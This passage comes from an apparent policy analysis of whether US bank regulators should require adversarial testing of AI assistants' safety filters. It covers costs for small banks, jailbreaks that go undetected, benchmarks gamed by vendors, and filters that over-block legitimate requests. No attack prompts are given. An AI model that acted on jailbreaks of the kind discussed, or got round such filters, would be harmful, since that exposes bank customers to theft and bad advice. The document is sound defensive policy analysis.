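The American Bankers Association welcomed SR 26-2 for leaving room for responsible innovation, according to American Banker. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) had made a more detailed case in an October 2025 letter to the White House science office, while SR 11-7 was still in force. It argued that the documentation, testing and validation expected under that guidance slowed banks' use of AI even where the risk was low, and that independent review was becoming burdensome as banks adopted more models. It wanted examiners to focus on actual risks instead of checking whether a bank had copied every detail of a control framework.

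The association also considered the treatment of banks unfair. An examiner can criticise a bank's model governance when no harm has occurred, but companies outside banking typically face scrutiny only when they break the law. That complaint is reasonable for tools whose mistakes are easy to see and correct, but less convincing for a safety filter. A bank may not notice a successful jailbreak, so the absence of known harm is weak evidence that the filter works.

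In its letter, the Consumer Bankers Association called the guidance an effective foundation and asked regulators to clarify how it applied to AI, not to withdraw it. SR 26-2 gave banks more freedom with generative AI but did not provide that clarification.

#### The burden on small banks

In its letter, the association says that community and mid-size banks have particular trouble getting test results from large AI vendors. Although 83% of its members hold more than $10 billion in assets, its concern about small banks is supported by a rough calculation. If banks earn 1% of their assets a year, the $335,000 evidence file proposed for Case A would cost an $80 billion bank about 0.04% of its annual profit and a $300 million bank 11%. Sharing the attack test among 50 banks would cut the small bank's bill to about $100,000, which is still more than 3% of its profit. Some small banks would reasonably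 decide not to offer an assistant that can make payments.

The association's own remedy would help. It wants regulators to use their power to examine vendors more often and to make a widely used vendor fix a problem for all its customers, rather than leaving each bank to deal with it. One examination of a filter vendor could spare banks a lot of duplicated work.

### The case for more oversight

In September 2026, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatened the financial system. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts the federal bank agencies, which had spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance, with the attorneys general, who wanted Congress to move the opposite way. Legislation could solve problems that the agencies' current powers leave unsolved, such as the wellness version of Case B. But a threat to the financial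 system is a much larger matter than a weak chatbot filter, and evidence of that threat does not necessarily show that chatbot filters are weak.

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, made a narrower demand in October. She asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, warning that these could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Her proposal would make it easier for examiners to raise a formal finding about a missing filter test before thieves had taken much money, though it would not create such a test. It would also revive the banks' complaint that examiners criticise paperwork when nothing has gone wrong.

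Harker thinks examiners can do a good deal with their existing tools, and they have continued to question banks since June. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve and two other top US regulators have been questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems. But if a bank answers that it has never tested its filter, examiners have few ways to make it do so. Warren wants to solve this problem.

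Insurers may not demand that banks run these tests if regulators don't. According to American Banker, insurers have had standard wording since January that lets them exclude generative AI from general liability policies. They have a reason to ask how well an assistant's filter works only if they cover the assistant. But the exclusion gives a bank more reason to test the filter, since the bank would bear more of the loss itself.

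#### The missing evidence on losses

Neither side has good public figures on how much harm weak filters cause. Anand and colleagues mention a hack of South Korean banks in which, according to the security company CrowdStrike, the attacker probably used AI tools. This is evidence that AI helps people attack banks, but not that attackers are getting past the filters on banks' own assistants.

A lack of reported losses doesn't show that filters are safe, because banks need not report small incidents and may record a jailbreak as an ordinary stolen login. Regulators could start by requiring banks to confidentially report successful attacks on their AI customer assistants. This would cost far less than a testing mandate and would help them judge whether a mandate is worth its cost. It would miss attacks that banks fail to notice, so it would work best alongside a duty to review disputed payments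 and samples of conversations.

### Four objections to a testing mandate

#### A fixed benchmark goes stale

Good evidence supports this objection, including the 57-point drop in Qwen3Guard's accuracy on Young's new prompts. If a regulation named a public list of attacks, vendors would train their filters on that list, and a pass would soon mean very little. Regulations are also slow to amend, so the list could remain in force long after attackers had switched to other methods.

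A regulator can avoid this by fixing the testers' minimum effort and what they must report, while leaving the choice of attacks to them. European rules for threat-led tests do roughly this, setting a minimum test length and minimum experience for testers. In Britain, CBEST was still finding weaknesses more than a decade after it began, so such tests seem to stay useful longer than a list of questions. No two teams try the same things, which makes companies harder to compare, so a regulator could also keep a secret set of prompts for comparisons and replace some of them every few months. Whether mandatory adaptive tests would work as well for filters as they do for networks is still debated.

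#### A pass mark rewards filters that block too much

In the Bloomberg study, a rule that considered only missed violations would have ranked ShieldGemma with expanded instructions first, even though that filter blocked nearly a third of ordinary business questions.

The rule should also limit wrongful blocks, and that limit would have to apply separately to each large language group, because an overall average can hide a high rate in one group. Suppose the rule allowed at most 2% of a bank's private test attacks to succeed and at most 1% of legitimate conversations to be wrongly blocked. The example file for Case A would pass, with rates of 2% and about 0.5%, even though the filter wrongly blocks 4% of Spanish conversations.

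Pass marks also penalise thorough testing. Suppose two banks use the same filter. One pays for 40 hours of attacks and finds nothing, while the other pays for 600 hours and finds two attacks that work. If any successful attack counts as a failure, only the bank that tested more thoroughly fails. For an adaptive test, a regulator would do better to require a minimum testing effort and a plan for fixing whatever the testers find. A pass mark makes more sense for a fixed set of private cases, where every version of the filter faces the same questions. Even there, setting the mark requires judgement, because studies of filters measure how often attacks succeed, not how many losses or injuries follow.

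#### Filed results could guide attackers

A stolen report could stay useful to attackers for a long time, because a bank may never fully fix the weakness it describes. This danger is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. CAISI's attacks carried over from one simulated setting to others, and in 2025 the OCC, a US bank regulator, told Congress that intruders had gained access to its staff's email.

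A regulator doesn't need to keep the prompts that got past the filter. The bank could hold them, let an examiner read them on its premises, and report only how much effort the testers spent, which kinds of attack worked and what the bank did about them. The yearly CBEST summary shows that a regulator can still publish general findings. The FDA would need more detail because it decides whether a device can go on sale. It also publishes summaries of its De Novo decisions, so it would have to leave the attacks out of those.

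Too much secrecy would keep banks from telling vendors about flaws that examiners find. The Consumer Bankers Association has asked regulators to let banks share supervisory information with vendors when they need a vendor's help to answer examiners. If an examiner tells Case A's bank that its rented filter misses mixed-language requests, the vendor is best placed to fix the filter for all its customers. A testing rule should state clearly that banks may share such results with their vendors.

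#### Testing diverts effort from limiting what the system can do

This objection is strongest in Case A. The adaptive test accounts for $240,000 of the file's $335,000 cost. If engineers needed 200 hours at $100 an hour to restrict look-ups to the logged-in customer, the bank would spend $20,000 and prevent a whole class of leaks, however an attacker worded the request. The poor performance of PIGuard and PromptGuard against adaptive attacks also supports putting such limits first.

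It is less clear that a testing duty would make banks neglect those limits. CBEST results fit either view. The basic failures that testers keep finding could mean that firms have their priorities wrong, but firms also learned of those failures through the tests.

A regulator could write the rule so that strong limits reduce the testing required. If Case A's limits hold with the filter switched off, the rest of the test could focus on what only the filter prevents, such as improper investment advice. If this cut the work from 1,200 hours to 400, the test would cost $80,000 instead of $240,000, and the bank would have a financial reason to set the limits first.

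Case B offers fewer opportunities of this kind. Its maker can use a fixed protocol for dosing instead of the language model, but the assistant still has to discuss symptoms, and it could tell someone having a heart attack to stay at home. Limiting its permissions would not prevent that answer. When the filter is the main safeguard left, testing it with attacks does not distract from safer design.
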